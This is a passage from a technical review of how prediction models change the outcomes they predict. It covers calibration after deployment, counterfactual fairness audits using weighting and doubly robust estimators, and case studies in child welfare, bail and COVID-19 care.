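At first, calibration reveals the harm that the AUC misses. The radiotherapy model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% now survive. By the mixture formula, a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if, in each group, either the treatment rate didn't change or treatment doesn't affect outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. This is too strong if treatment has drawbacks that the outcome doesn't include. If the centre had stopped treatment only for patients with slow-growing tumours, the model would have stayed perfectly calibrated and 100 patients would have been spared the side effects.

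Retraining removes the warning, because a model fitted to the new records predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, and 20% survive while the centre goes on withholding radiotherapy. The retrained model is calibrated and performatively stable, with an AUC of 0.75. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, but under a strict cutoff the centre has withheld radiotherapy from every recent patient with a fast-growing tumour, so it has no uninfluenced recent outcomes for this group. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) derive conditions under which a developer can instead retrain a model to estimate risk under a baseline policy without the system, in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*.

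### Richer features and partial compliance

Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave richer features and more varied earlier policies to future work. Their warning still applies in those settings, which can include their simple case, but the table no longer works once treatment changes in both groups. Suppose the centre used to treat half the patients in each group, and now treats all the slow-growing tumours and none of the fast-growing ones. If treatment raises survival from 60% to 80% with slow-growing tumours and from 20% to 50% with fast-growing ones, the AUC rises but overall survival falls from 52.5% to 50%. If treatment instead raises survival with fast-growing tumours from 20% to only 30%, the AUC still rises, and overall survival rises from 47.5% to 50%.

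Partial compliance is less of a problem for the table. If doctors ignored the model and kept treating half the patients with fast-growing tumours, that group's survival would fall to 35% and the AUC would rise to 0.68. The direction of the change still indicates harm, as long as treatment in the other group stays the same. The AUC also does not reflect how many cases an organisation can handle. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) proposes a replacement, OpAUC, that includes capacity and how people respond to the system.

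The calibration theorem is more fragile, because its proof requires all patients with the same score to be of the same kind. Suppose patients in groups A and B all have a score of 50%, because half of each group used to get a treatment that lowers risk from 60% to 40%. After deployment, doctors treat everyone with this score in group A and no one in group B. The event rate falls to 40% in group A and rises to 60% in group B. If the groups are equal in size, the average is still 50% and the model still looks calibrated, although more patients in group B are harmed because none of them get the treatment.

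An auditor would find this by checking calibration within each group. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives a similar example with 50 men and 50 women. The model is calibrated overall, but ten men with a score of 80% have a true risk of 40%, and ten women with a score of 20% have a true risk of 60%. A doctor who treats everyone with a score above 50% makes the wrong decision for all twenty.

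### Accurate predictions are always possible

Even calibration within every group is weak evidence that a system does any good, because a developer can achieve it however people respond to the predictions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves this for outcome performativity. The developer makes forecasts one at a time, adjusting each to offset past errors on similar cases. The final predictor uses a randomly chosen rule from those used along the way. Its forecasts match the outcomes they bring about on every test in a chosen collection, such as the average error within a group, and the remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases.

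The proof works with any kind of features and allows outcomes to jump at a cutoff. It also allows partial compliance, as long as the chance that a doctor acts depends only on the patient's features and the forecast. The result depends on choosing forecasts at random. In the earlier counterexample to retraining, where doctors gave a perfect drug at any score of 50% or more, no single forecast could come true. But a predictor can give a random half of the patients a score of 50%, so that they get the drug, and the rest 49.9%, so that they don't. Its scores are then almost exactly right on average, since half of all the patients have the event.

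Such a predictor can even be inaccurate. In Perdomo's example, the event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point less likely for higher ones. A predictor that alternates at random between 50% and a forecast just above it is calibrated in the same approximate sense, but its mean squared error is about 0.25, close to the worst possible here. A forecast of 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, with an error of only 0.01. A forecast of 100% would make it happen 99% of the time, with the same error, so squared error is no basis for choosing between a future in which almost nobody has the event and one in which almost everybody does.

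Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, examine what happens when a developer aims for the lowest performative risk instead. They study a yes-or-no outcome with no features, whose rate responds to the forecast in a straight line. The mean squared error is

(forecast − event rate)² + event rate × (1 − event rate).

The second term is smallest when the event rate is near 0% or 100%, so a biased forecast can lower the total error, as in the coin example. Another case in the paper is a drug with a placebo effect. Suppose 60% of patients would recover without any influence from the forecast, and the actual recovery rate is a weighted average of that 60% and the forecast, with a weight of 0.3 on the forecast. A forecast of 60% would come true, but a forecast of 67.5% has the smallest error, even though only 62.25% of patients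 would then recover. Slightly more patients recover than the original 60%, but the company has overstated the drug's success by 5.25 percentage points.

If half the patients ignored the forecast, its weight would halve and the bias would shrink. Tsoy and colleagues suggest that their results may carry over to more complex settings if the response is weak, since a straight line approximates a smooth response over a short range. They don't prove this for models with features, and the approximation may not hold at a treatment cutoff, where the response isn't smooth.

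### Equal accuracy with unequal effects

Equal accuracy across groups after deployment therefore does not show that the groups benefit equally or that neither is harmed. Suppose the cancer centre serves two groups, each with equal numbers of fast-growing and slow-growing tumours. Group A consists of the radiotherapy patients above, all of whom used to get treatment. Nobody in group B used to get it, and 20% of those with fast-growing tumours and 40% of those with slow-growing tumours survived. In group B, however, radiotherapy raises survival with slow-growing tumours to 70%. The centre now treats only slow-growing tumours in both groups.

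In both groups, survival is now 20% with fast-growing tumours and 70% with slow-growing ones. Sensitivity, specificity and the AUC are the same for both groups, so the model satisfies equalized odds, and after retraining it is calibrated in each group. But overall survival has fallen from 60% to 45% in group A and risen from 30% to 45% in group B.

Correcting for treatment would not reveal the harm. Without treatment, survival would be 20% and 70% in group A, and 20% and 40% in group B, which gives counterfactual AUCs of 0.75 and 0.62. An auditor would conclude that the model works better for group A, the group that the new policy harmed. To measure benefit, the auditor has to compare each group's outcomes with and without the system. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that an auditor who simply compares outcomes before and after deployment can mistake other changes in care for the system's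 effect. They recommend giving the model to randomly selected caregivers.

Accuracy is better evidence of benefit when a prediction can't alter what it predicts. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a randomised trial of earlier models to calculate upper and lower bounds on outcomes under a new one. It assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one, and that predictions don't change the true label. In the paper's example, a model helps radiologists read chest X-rays, and its predictions don't affect whether the patient has pneumonia. Trial data can refute the first assumption but can't confirm it. The radiotherapy model violates both assumptions, because its predictions affect who survives, and some patients whose deaths it correctly predicted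 would have lived if it had predicted survival.

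## Estimating untreated outcomes from case records

An auditor who can't run an experiment has only the decision system's records, which lack Y0 for every treated case. Standard fairness metrics don't fill that gap. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, found 63 metrics in 42 studies. Of these, 48 check predictions against outcome labels and compare the results across groups, while the other 15 use no outcomes. The review can't show how often audits correct for treatment, because it excluded causal definitions of fairness that need counterfactual predictions. In one of its examples from practice, researchers compared the accuracy of a deterioration index from Epic, a maker of medical records software, across patient groups, defining deterioration as mechanical ventilation, transfer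 to intensive care or death. Correcting for treatment may matter here because hospital staff try to prevent ventilation and death, and a transfer to intensive care is itself a treatment.

Matos and colleagues advise auditors to use the recorded outcomes if they are an acceptable reference, and otherwise to choose metrics that don't require outcomes. Another option, from biostatistics, is to estimate the untreated outcomes and compute the usual metrics from those. Coston, Mishler and colleagues developed this method for fairness audits in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2020), with child welfare hotlines as their main application.

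### Partial corrections

An audit that uses all recorded outcomes can also lead an organisation to choose the wrong model, because a model performs better on those records if it gives low scores to people whom treatment usually saves.

An auditor can avoid this by looking only at untreated cases, but those cases may not resemble the treated ones. For example, hotline staff are more likely to investigate a call if the alleged abuser has a history of abuse. Such calls come with more information, so a model may rank them more accurately than calls about families with little history. An audit of only uninvestigated calls would miss this difference.

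An analyst might instead add treatment to the model as a predictor to control for it. For treated cases, the model then predicts risk with treatment. In the two-group example, it would predict 13.3% for a treated flagged patient, whose risk without treatment was 66.7%. When Coston and colleagues tried this on simulated data, the model severely underestimated the untreated risk of treated cases, and an audit of untreated cases alone didn't reveal the problem. Adding treatment helps only if the analyst computes everyone's risk with that input set to "untreated".

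### Weighting the untreated cases

A full correction rests on consistency, overlap and the absence of unmeasured confounding, which statisticians also call exchangeability or ignorability. Let X now stand for everything recorded about a case, including its group and score, and let π(X) be its propensity. In this notation, the last two assumptions are:

- Exchangeability: Y0 is independent of T among cases with the same X.
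- Overlap: π(X) < 1 for every kind of case.

Overlap has to hold in one direction only. If nobody ever treats a certain kind of case, its untreated outcomes are all on record. Together, the assumptions give

E[Y0 | X] = E[Y0 | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

The first step uses exchangeability and the second uses consistency, while overlap ensures there are untreated cases to average over. The auditor can therefore estimate the untreated risk of treated cases from untreated cases with the same X. Once a system is in use, X should include the score, because clinicians act on it. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) adds that exchangeability is more plausible if the score largely determines the decision, since little else then influences who gets treatment.

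Inverse probability weighting gives each untreated case a weight of 1/(1 − π(X)), so that it also represents similar treated cases. Flagged patients in group A have a propensity of 0.75, so each untreated one has a weight of 4. The records contain 40 untreated flagged patients in group A who had the event and 20 who did not. After weighting, the 40 count as 160, which is the original number, and the 20 count as 80. Unflagged patients have a propensity of zero and keep a weight of 1. Sensitivity is then 160 out of 200, or 80%, and the false positive rate is 80 out of 800, or 10%. In group B, each untreated flagged patient has a weight of 4/3, so the 120 who had the event count as 160 and the 60 who did not count as 80.

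| | All recorded outcomes | Untreated cases only | Weighted untreated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, group A | 61.5% | 50% | 80% |
| Sensitivity, group B | 76.2% | 75% | 80% |
| False positive rate, group A | 19.6% | 2.7% | 10% |
| False positive rate, group B | 13.5% | 7.7% | 10% |
| Precision, group A | 26.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Precision, group B | 53.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The weights are exact here because the example specifies the propensities. In practice, an auditor has to estimate the propensities, usually by regressing treatment on X. If the auditor estimated group A's propensity as 0.70, the 40 events would count as 133, and the estimated sensitivity would be 76.9%.

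### The doubly robust estimator

The auditor can also fit a model of the untreated risk, μ0(X), to the untreated cases and use its predictions for everybody. For the 240 flagged patients in group A, this gives 160 expected events if the model correctly predicts a risk of 66.7%, but only 120 if it wrongly predicts 50%.

The doubly robust estimator combines this outcome model with the weights. For each case, it computes

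φ = μ0(X) + [(1 − T) / (1 − π(X))] · (Y − μ0(X)).

A treated case contributes its predicted risk. An untreated case contributes its predicted risk plus a weighted correction for the prediction's error. The estimate is correct if either the outcome model or the propensity model is correct. Suppose the propensity model is right but the outcome model wrongly predicts a 50% risk, or 30 events among the 60 untreated flagged patients in group A, when 40 occurred. The ten extra events, weighted by 4, add 40 to the 120 predicted for all flagged patients in the group, which gives the correct total of 160. If instead the outcome model is right and the propensity model is wrong, the errors among the untreated patients sum to zero, so the wrong weight doesn't change the total.

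When both models are wrong, the error of the estimate depends on the product of their errors. With a predicted risk of 50% and a propensity of 0.70, the estimate is 153 events, which is 7 too few. The outcome model alone would give 40 too few, and the weights alone 27 too few. Mishler and colleagues prove more generally that if the error of each model shrinks with the fourth root of the number of cases, the error of the estimated metric shrinks with the square root, as it does for a simple average. Auditors can therefore use flexible machine learning for both models and still calculate valid confidence intervals, provided that they fit the models on one part of the records and compute the metric on another. A confounder missing from the data distorts both models, so neither can correct for it.

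Once every case has a φ, the auditor puts it in place of the outcome. With F equal to 1 for a flagged case and 0 otherwise, and with sums taken over one group at a time,

sensitivity = Σ Fφ / Σ φ

false positive rate = Σ F(1 − φ) / Σ (1 − φ)

precision = Σ Fφ / Σ F.

To check calibration, the auditor sorts cases into bands by score and compares the average φ in each band with the scores there.

A single φ can be negative or greater than 1, even if both models are correct. In group A, for example, an untreated flagged patient has a φ of 2 with the event and −2 without it. These values average out in a large group, but in a small one the estimated error rate can fall below zero or exceed 100%. In *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023) prefer plain weighting partly for this reason. They also argue that hospitals often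 know which facts guide a treatment decision, while the biology behind an outcome is harder to model.

### Child welfare calls in Allegheny County

Coston and colleagues used these estimators to compare a model trained on all recorded outcomes with one trained only on untreated cases to predict Y0. They first simulated 100,000 cases, so they knew both potential outcomes for each. Treatment cut the risk of the event by 90% and reached 40% of one group and 71% of the other. Without treatment, 40% of cases would have had the event, but only 17% did. The model trained on all recorded outcomes performed better when evaluated against those outcomes, but worse when evaluated against the true untreated outcomes. The doubly robust evaluation came closest to the result from the true untreated outcomes. The simulation was an easy test because the formulas for the propensity and the untreated risk were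 both correct.

The real data covered over 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with more than 1,000 features per call. The treatment was an investigation of the family, and the event was another referral to the hotline within six months. Earlier researchers had predicted whether officials would place a child outside the home, but that outcome appears only in investigated cases, so researchers can't use it to estimate what happens without an investigation.

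The ranking of the models reversed again. The model trained on recorded outcomes did better when evaluated on those outcomes, there was no difference between the models on uninvestigated calls, and the model of untreated risk had better ranking and calibration under the doubly robust evaluation. The calibration results by race also changed. The model of untreated risk appeared poorly calibrated by race when measured against recorded outcomes, because Black families were more likely to be investigated, which lowered their recorded risk. Under the doubly robust evaluation, it was well calibrated for both Black and white families, and the other model underestimated the risk for both.

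The winning model also served as the outcome model in φ, so this evaluation is not fully independent of it. For an investigated call, φ is the model's prediction. Only the weighted errors on similar uninvestigated calls can reveal the model's mistakes, so the result depends on having such calls and good weights.

Coston and colleagues had no true outcomes to check against, so they tested the models against social workers' later decisions. If half of all calls were investigated, as was the case at the time, the model trained on recorded outcomes would screen out nearly half of the cases that had ended in a placement outside the home. The model of untreated risk would send 73% of those cases to investigation. For predicting placement, the model trained on recorded outcomes had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the model of untreated risk had an AUC of 0.62. For predicting the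 decision to offer a family services, the AUCs were 0.40 and 0.63, respectively.

These checks support the correction, but they assume that social workers judge risk well. If social workers removed children from some families too readily, a model that shared their bias would score higher. Coston and colleagues also built both models from the records, so the data predate the use of either model. The study therefore shows that past investigations distort an evaluation, but it doesn't test the method on a system whose own scores influence the decisions.

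### When equal observed rates imply equal counterfactual rates

Coston and colleagues also asked when a model that is fair on recorded outcomes is fair on untreated ones. The simplest case concerns event rates, which some fairness methods try to equalise before training. In any group,

observed event rate = untreated event rate − net share of people whose event treatment prevented.

In the two-group example, the observed rate is 20% − 9.6% = 10.4% for group A and 20% − 3.2% = 16.8% for group B. Two groups with equal observed rates have equal untreated rates only if treatment prevented the event in the same share of each group.

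Their theorems give a similar balance condition for equal predictive values and another for equalized odds. In each case, parity on the recorded outcomes implies parity on the untreated outcomes if and only if the condition holds. For equalized odds, the following facts together are sufficient:

- Both the observed and the untreated event rates are the same in the two groups.
- Among people with the same flag and the same untreated outcome, both groups are equally likely to get treatment.
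- The joint distribution of flags, treatments and treated outcomes is the same in both groups.

Few real organisations fit this description. An organisation doesn't fit if its officials treat one group more readily than the other at the same level of risk, or if treatment leaves one group with a higher risk than the other. The balance condition can still hold if several differences happen to cancel exactly, but Coston and colleagues see no reason to expect that. The theorems hold even with unmeasured confounding because they concern the true rates rather than estimates of them.

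A developer who equalises the wrong rates can therefore create a disparity. In the simulated data, the model of untreated risk had equal error rates for both groups when measured against untreated outcomes. Coston and colleagues then applied a standard method that adjusts scores until the groups' generalised error rates match on observed outcomes. Generalised error rates use scores instead of flags. For example, the generalised false negative rate is the average of 1 minus the score among people who have the event.

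| Generalised false negative rate | More-treated group | Less-treated group |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, before the adjustment | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Observed, after | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Counterfactual, before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Counterfactual, after | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The adjustment removed an observed gap of 0.02 but created a counterfactual gap of 0.06 that disadvantaged the group already getting less treatment. It also raised the error rate of both groups. The counterfactual gap after the adjustment was only about 0.01 when Coston and colleagues made the treatment prevent 70% of events instead of 90%. They ran this test only on simulated data, because the Allegheny data showed little difference between racial groups to correct.

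### Equalising the counterfactual error rates

Mishler and colleagues developed a method for satisfying counterfactual equalized odds, which requires the flag to be independent of group among people with the same Y0. They show why this matters with a hypothetical school district that gives tutors to students at risk of failing. Without a tutor, 40% of students in the minority group and 20% in the majority group would fail. Before the district has a model, 60% of the minority students who need a tutor get one, compared with 40% of those in the majority group. A developer then builds a model that satisfies equalized odds on the recorded results, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, and the district tutors exactly the students it flags.

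If tutoring always works, most minority students who needed a tutor are recorded as passing, and the model flags few students who pass. The share of students in need who get a tutor falls from 60% to 38% in the minority group and rises from 40% to 52% in the majority group. A model that met the criterion on untreated outcomes would reach the same share of students in need in both groups.

The method randomly changes an existing flag, with a probability that depends only on the person's group and original flag. An optimisation program finds the four probabilities that give the fewest errors while keeping the gaps in counterfactual error rates below a chosen limit. The estimates come from the doubly robust formulas.

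Mishler and colleagues tested the method on records of 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The records date from after the county began using COMPAS. They counted defendants as treated if they spent more than three days in jail after arrest, and defined Y0 as whether a defendant would reoffend within two years if released sooner. They estimated counterfactual false positive rates of 43% for Black defendants and 24% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 30% and 53%. With the gap between groups in each error rate limited to five percentage points, the adjusted flags had false positive rates of 39% for Black defendants and 42% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 36% and 41%.

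This kind of fairness can make some people worse off. The adjustment changed 9% of the high-risk flags of Black defendants to low risk, but it also flagged 23% of low-risk white defendants, chosen at random, as high risk. The estimates are uncertain because the data included only sex, age, prior crimes and the seriousness of the charge, and a judge deciding on bail knows more. Mishler and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration and decline to draw strong conclusions about COMPAS.

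They also used the Allegheny calls with their own new model, so the data again predate the model. They removed the roughly 20% of calls with an estimated propensity above 0.99, although keeping them made little difference. The method produced a tool that flagged almost nobody when they counted a false positive as more than 1.5 times as bad as a false negative, and one that flagged everybody when they counted a false negative as more than twice as bad as a false positive. Neither tool would help a call screener, even though both satisfy counterfactual equalized odds.

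### Auditing a COVID-19 model in use

Wastvedt and colleagues extended the criterion to groups that combine several characteristics, such as older Black patients. Because many groups produce many pairwise gaps in counterfactual error rates, they summarise the gaps by their average, maximum and variance. If three groups have false negative rates of 10%, 10% and 40%, the gaps are 0, 30 and 30 percentage points, with an average of 20 and a maximum of 30. When there are many groups, one badly served group may barely raise the average, but it will raise the maximum.

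Chance alone produces gaps between small groups, and the metrics use absolute values, so these gaps don't cancel out. In simulations with nearly equal true error rates, every estimation method overstated the unfairness in small samples. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore compare each metric with its value after randomly shuffling the group labels, which breaks any link between group and error. The unfairness value, or u-value, is the share of shuffles in which the real metric exceeds the shuffled one by more than a tolerance δ. If the average gap is 15 points and shuffling usually gives about 3, the difference is usually about 12 points. With a tolerance of 10 points, the difference exceeds the tolerance in nearly every shuffle, so the u-value is close to 1.

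A low u-value is evidence that any unfairness is within the tolerance. The auditor presumes that the model is unfair until the data show otherwise, whereas an ordinary significance test starts from the presumption that it is fair. An auditor who runs an ordinary test with little data will probably find no significant difference, and a company may present that as proof of fairness.

The researchers applied this to a model that a large health system in the American Midwest used to predict severe COVID-19. Its scores informed decisions about transferring patients to a hospital dedicated to the disease. The audit covered 3,519 adults who tested positive between October 2020 and December 2021. Unlike the Allegheny calls, these cases occurred while the audited scores were influencing treatment. The treatment was the transfer, so Y0 was what would have happened to a patient who stayed at the first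 hospital and received whatever care it gave. A score of 0.15, roughly the 80th percentile, counted as a flag.

With a tolerance of 10 points, large u-values for the average and maximum gaps indicated unfairness, while the variance passed the test. Most of the unfairness was between patients under 55 and older patients, with smaller differences by race within each age group. The health system had built the model to predict intensive care, ventilation or death, but the audit used readmission or death within 30 days as the outcome. Some of the measured errors may therefore reflect the difference between those outcomes.

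Before computing the metrics, Wastvedt and colleagues excluded 19 patients with a propensity above 0.7, reasoning that they would probably have been transferred whatever their score. This cutoff limits the weights to about 3.3, compared with 100 under the Allegheny study's cutoff of 0.99. It removed very few patients here, but it would remove every flagged patient in group A of the two-group example, and the measured sensitivity would be zero.

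### Small groups and groups nobody named

The COVID-19 audit put everyone who was neither white nor Black into one group, because smaller groups had too few patients. The weighted false negative rate relies on untreated patients who had the event, and its numerator includes only those whom the model missed. A group of 50 patients may contain one such person or none. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, rewrite the rate for group a as

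FNR(a) = overall FNR × (group a's share of missed patients / group a's share of all patients with Y0 = 1).

If the overall rate is 20%, and a group makes up 3% of the missed patients but 2% of all those who would have the event without treatment, the group's rate is 20% × 3/2, or 30%. Regression models estimate both shares, so patients from other groups add information. The method can also use records without scores or outcomes to estimate how group membership relates to other features.

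The method also assumes that group membership does not help predict the untreated outcome Y0 once the auditor knows the other recorded features. This is a demanding assumption for a fairness audit, because it fails if one group has a higher untreated risk for reasons missing from the records, such as worse housing. The method still performed well in simulations that violated the assumption.

The method gave separate estimates for five racial and ethnic groups among 3,649 patients of the same health system, again from the period when the model was in use. It made the estimate for Black patients much more precise, although only 11 of them were in the untreated, missed category that the older method relied on. For the about 55 American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the confidence interval ran from 0 to 100%. The 8,449 outside patients were too different, so the procedure gave their data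 a weight of 0.4% and borrowing contributed almost nothing.

Neher and Wolfson's unfairness tree searches the records for groups in which predictions and untreated outcomes disagree, including groups an auditor wouldn't think to check. It sorts patients by one feature, such as age, and computes running totals of predicted risk and of doubly robust estimates of Y0, each as a share of its final sum. If patients up to 60 account for 30% of the predicted risk but 20% of the estimated untreated events, the gap at that age is 10 points. The algorithm finds the largest gap for each feature and uses random shuffles to check whether it could be due to chance. It then splits the patients on the feature with the strongest evidence of a gap and repeats the search within each part. In simulations with 1,000 patients, it made a split in 4.8% of datasets where the model was fair and in 94% of those with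 strong miscalibration.

Neher and Wolfson demonstrated the method on 30,510 patients from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments from the early 1990s. The trial had randomly assigned these patients to one of two clot-dissolving drugs, streptokinase or tPA. Y0 was death within 30 days on streptokinase, so "untreated" here means treated with streptokinase rather than tPA. Neher and Wolfson fitted six models to part of the trial data. All six had similar overall accuracy, but the trees found groups for which each model was poorly calibrated. For example, one of the more detailed models underestimated the risk for 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease.

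The groups showed similar differences in patients held out from the search. This suggests that many of the differences were real, and it makes the study good evidence for the search procedure. But the study is a weak test of the treatment correction, because the data predate the models and drugs were assigned at random, so nothing in the trial could confound the estimates of Y0.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual fairness"

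The name of this approach can be confusing because counterfactual fairness more commonly means that a decision would stay the same if the person belonged to a different group, as Matos and colleagues define it in their glossary. Coston, Mishler, Wastvedt and their colleagues instead imagine changing a person's treatment while keeping their group the same.

These researchers reject the use of the more common definition for risk models. Wastvedt and colleagues argue that its causal assumptions are hard to justify for socially constructed characteristics such as race. Coston and colleagues add that it can lead to the wrong decision. They imagine a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. She might not need a tutor if she had been a boy all along, so a school that followed this definition might refuse her one.

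Souligne and Subbian (2026) mix the two meanings in *FairLogue*, a software toolkit with three components for auditing clinical models. They describe the second component as a "faithful translation" of the framework by Wastvedt and colleagues from one programming language to another, but they also say it measures how predictions would differ if people were randomly assigned other identities while their treatment stayed the same. Wastvedt and colleagues don't measure this. They shuffle group labels only to see how large the gaps would be by chance, and they calculate error rates using everybody's real group.

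The formula for the false positive rate in the *FairLogue* paper also leaves out the propensity weights, so it evaluates untreated cases only. The formula for the false negative rate contains Y0 itself, which auditors cannot observe for treated patients. The software may still apply the weights, but an auditor should check its code before relying on it.

Souligne and Subbian report results only for the other two components, which don't correct for treatment. They trained a model to predict which of 3,880 glaucoma patients would have surgery within six months of diagnosis, so the data predate any use of the model. Using the first component, they found a sensitivity of 78% for white women and 45% for white men. The third component, which treats group membership as the thing to change, gave u-values near zero. This would normally suggest that the model is fair, but Souligne and Subbian caution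 that it can also happen when group and outcome are only weakly related. Surgery is also a decision that doctors and patients make, so if doctors offered it less readily to one group, the records would show fewer surgeries in that group even if the disease were just as severe.

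## Simulated deployments and continuous monitoring

An auditor who estimates untreated outcomes from case records can't check the estimates against the true outcomes. Researchers can check such estimates in a simulation, because they generate each patient's outcomes with and without treatment and decide how clinicians respond to the model. Simulations can also show how quickly an auditor would notice a model getting worse while clinicians are acting on its predictions.

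Ansari and colleagues took a published model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients and altered the records used to test it. When the model flagged a patient who had received no intervention, they added one with a set probability, and each added intervention had a set chance of preventing the event. As both probabilities approached 1, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The model's scores had not changed, but the simulated interventions had removed events among flagged patients, so the patients who still had events tended to have low scores.

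### Simulated clinicians who follow alerts

Ansari and colleagues' main simulation has a million patients and 100 clinicians. Some of a patient's risk factors are available to both the model and the clinicians, some only to the clinicians, and some to neither. An alert makes treatment more likely, and treatment lowers the risk of the event. Across 100 runs, they made alerts more and more influential but kept the model the same, so its true accuracy stayed constant.

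They ran this in four scenarios. In the simplest, a hospital introduces a new treatment together with the model. In another, the treatment already exists and the model prompts clinicians to use it more. In the remaining two, clinicians are also less likely to give the treatment when the model doesn't issue an alert, and one of these two adds a new laboratory test that leads clinicians to use the same treatment more.

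When the share of patients treated had risen by 16 percentage points, observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and observed precision by about 65%. A model with a true sensitivity of 80% would then appear to have a sensitivity of 48%. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios. They were least stable at very high thresholds, where few patients trigger an alert.

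The simulation tests the correction under favourable conditions. Clinicians in the simulation can see risk factors that are unavailable to the model, but Ansari and colleagues gave those factors no weight in the treatment decision in any scenario. The simulation therefore has no unmeasured confounding, the problem most likely to make the correction fail in a real hospital.

### Recovering sensitivity from event rates

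The correction starts from the patients the model missed. Sensitivity is 1 minus the share of events that happen to unflagged patients. If the model affects care only through its alerts, an auditor can count those events directly, and only the total number of events needs correcting. Let Δ be the model's effect on the event rate, meaning the rate with the model minus the rate without it. Then

sensitivity = 1 − P(event and no flag) / (P(event) − Δ).

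In group A of the two-group example, the observed event rate is 0.104. The model lowered it by 0.096, so Δ is −0.096 and the rate without the model is 0.2. Unflagged patients had 40 of the events in this group of 1,000, or 0.04 per group member. Sensitivity is therefore 1 − 0.04/0.2, or 80%, instead of the observed 61.5%. For precision, the auditor subtracts Δ/P(flag) from the observed figure, which gives 26.7% + 0.096/0.24 = 66.7%.

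The auditor still has to find Δ. If nothing else at the hospital had changed, the event rate from before deployment would be enough, but Ansari and colleagues consider this assumption untestable and often false. They instead use

Δ = (effect of treatment × share treated) after deployment − (effect of treatment × share treated) before.

The effect in each period is the average among the patients treated in that period. In group A, clinicians treated nobody before deployment and 18% of patients afterwards, and treatment lowered the treated patients' risk by 53.3 percentage points. Multiplying the treated share by this effect gives −0.096.

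Unlike weighting the untreated cases, this approach can work even if clinicians now treat every flagged patient, because the treatment effect can come from records that predate the model. This requires that the hospital used the treatment on similar patients before, that the effect has stayed the same, and that the estimate of the effect is free of unmeasured confounding.

An error in that estimate matters more for some groups than for others. Ansari and colleagues show that if the estimated effect is wrong by the same amount before and after deployment, the error in precision is

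error in the effect × (increase in share treated / share flagged).

In the example, the model added 18 treatments for every 24 alerts in group A, but only 6 for every 24 in group B. If an auditor underestimated the treatment's effect by 10 percentage points in both groups, estimated precision would be 7.5 points too low in group A and 2.5 points too low in group B. The auditor would then report a 5-point gap that doesn't exist. Ansari and colleagues tested only the whole population, where this kind of error can't appear as a gap between groups.

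They also point out that the error almost vanishes when capacity is fixed. If an intensive care unit is always full, a model can change which patients get a bed but not how many. However, this change may also alter the bias in the estimated effect, and then the errors before and after deployment no longer cancel.

### When a missing alert changes care

Negative predictive value needs no correction as long as the model affects care only through its alerts. But suppose 40 unflagged patients in group A would have the event if untreated. Before deployment, doctors treated half of them and prevented 16 events, so negative predictive value was 96.8%. After deployment, the doctors take the absence of an alert as reassurance and stop treating these patients, so all 40 have the event and negative predictive value drops to 94.7%. An auditor who assumed that unflagged patients were unaffected would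 miss the harm and enter the wrong number of missed events into the sensitivity formula. Two of the scenarios simulated by Ansari and colleagues allow this kind of response, but the good results there don't prove that the formula is safe when the response is strong.

The laboratory test creates a different difficulty, because it changes care for patients without an alert even if the model has no influence. For that case, Ansari and colleagues take these patients' event rate from records made before deployment. Their method covers only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, whereas many hospital warning systems update a patient's score repeatedly.

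### Without treatment or without the model

Ansari and colleagues compare the model's flags with what would have happened without the model. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the outcome under standard care, with no additional intervention, as the baseline. The two baselines can produce different audit results if doctors already used the treatment before the model was introduced.

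Suppose doctors were already treating a random half of the patients in group A whom the model would later flag, and none in group B. As before, treatment prevents 80% of events. Without any treatment, each group would have 160 events among flagged patients and 40 among unflagged ones. Without the model, group B would still have those numbers, but the doctors would have prevented 64 events among flagged patients in group A, leaving 96.

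| Baseline | Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| No treatment | Precision | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| No model | Sensitivity | 70.6% | 80% |
| No model | Precision | 40% | 66.7% |

Both audits are correct. The model identifies patients who need treatment equally well in the two groups, so it passes an audit against the untreated outcome. It fails an audit against the outcome without the model because doctors were already saving many of the patients it flags in group A. The gap comes from earlier medical practice, so an auditor would be wrong to blame the model for it.

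An auditor checking whether the model measures need equally well for everyone should use the untreated outcome. For a hospital deciding whether to keep paying for the software, the other baseline is more useful: how many flagged patients would have had the event under the earlier care. That baseline becomes harder to define over time, because after several years few people can say how doctors would now treat patients if the software had never existed.

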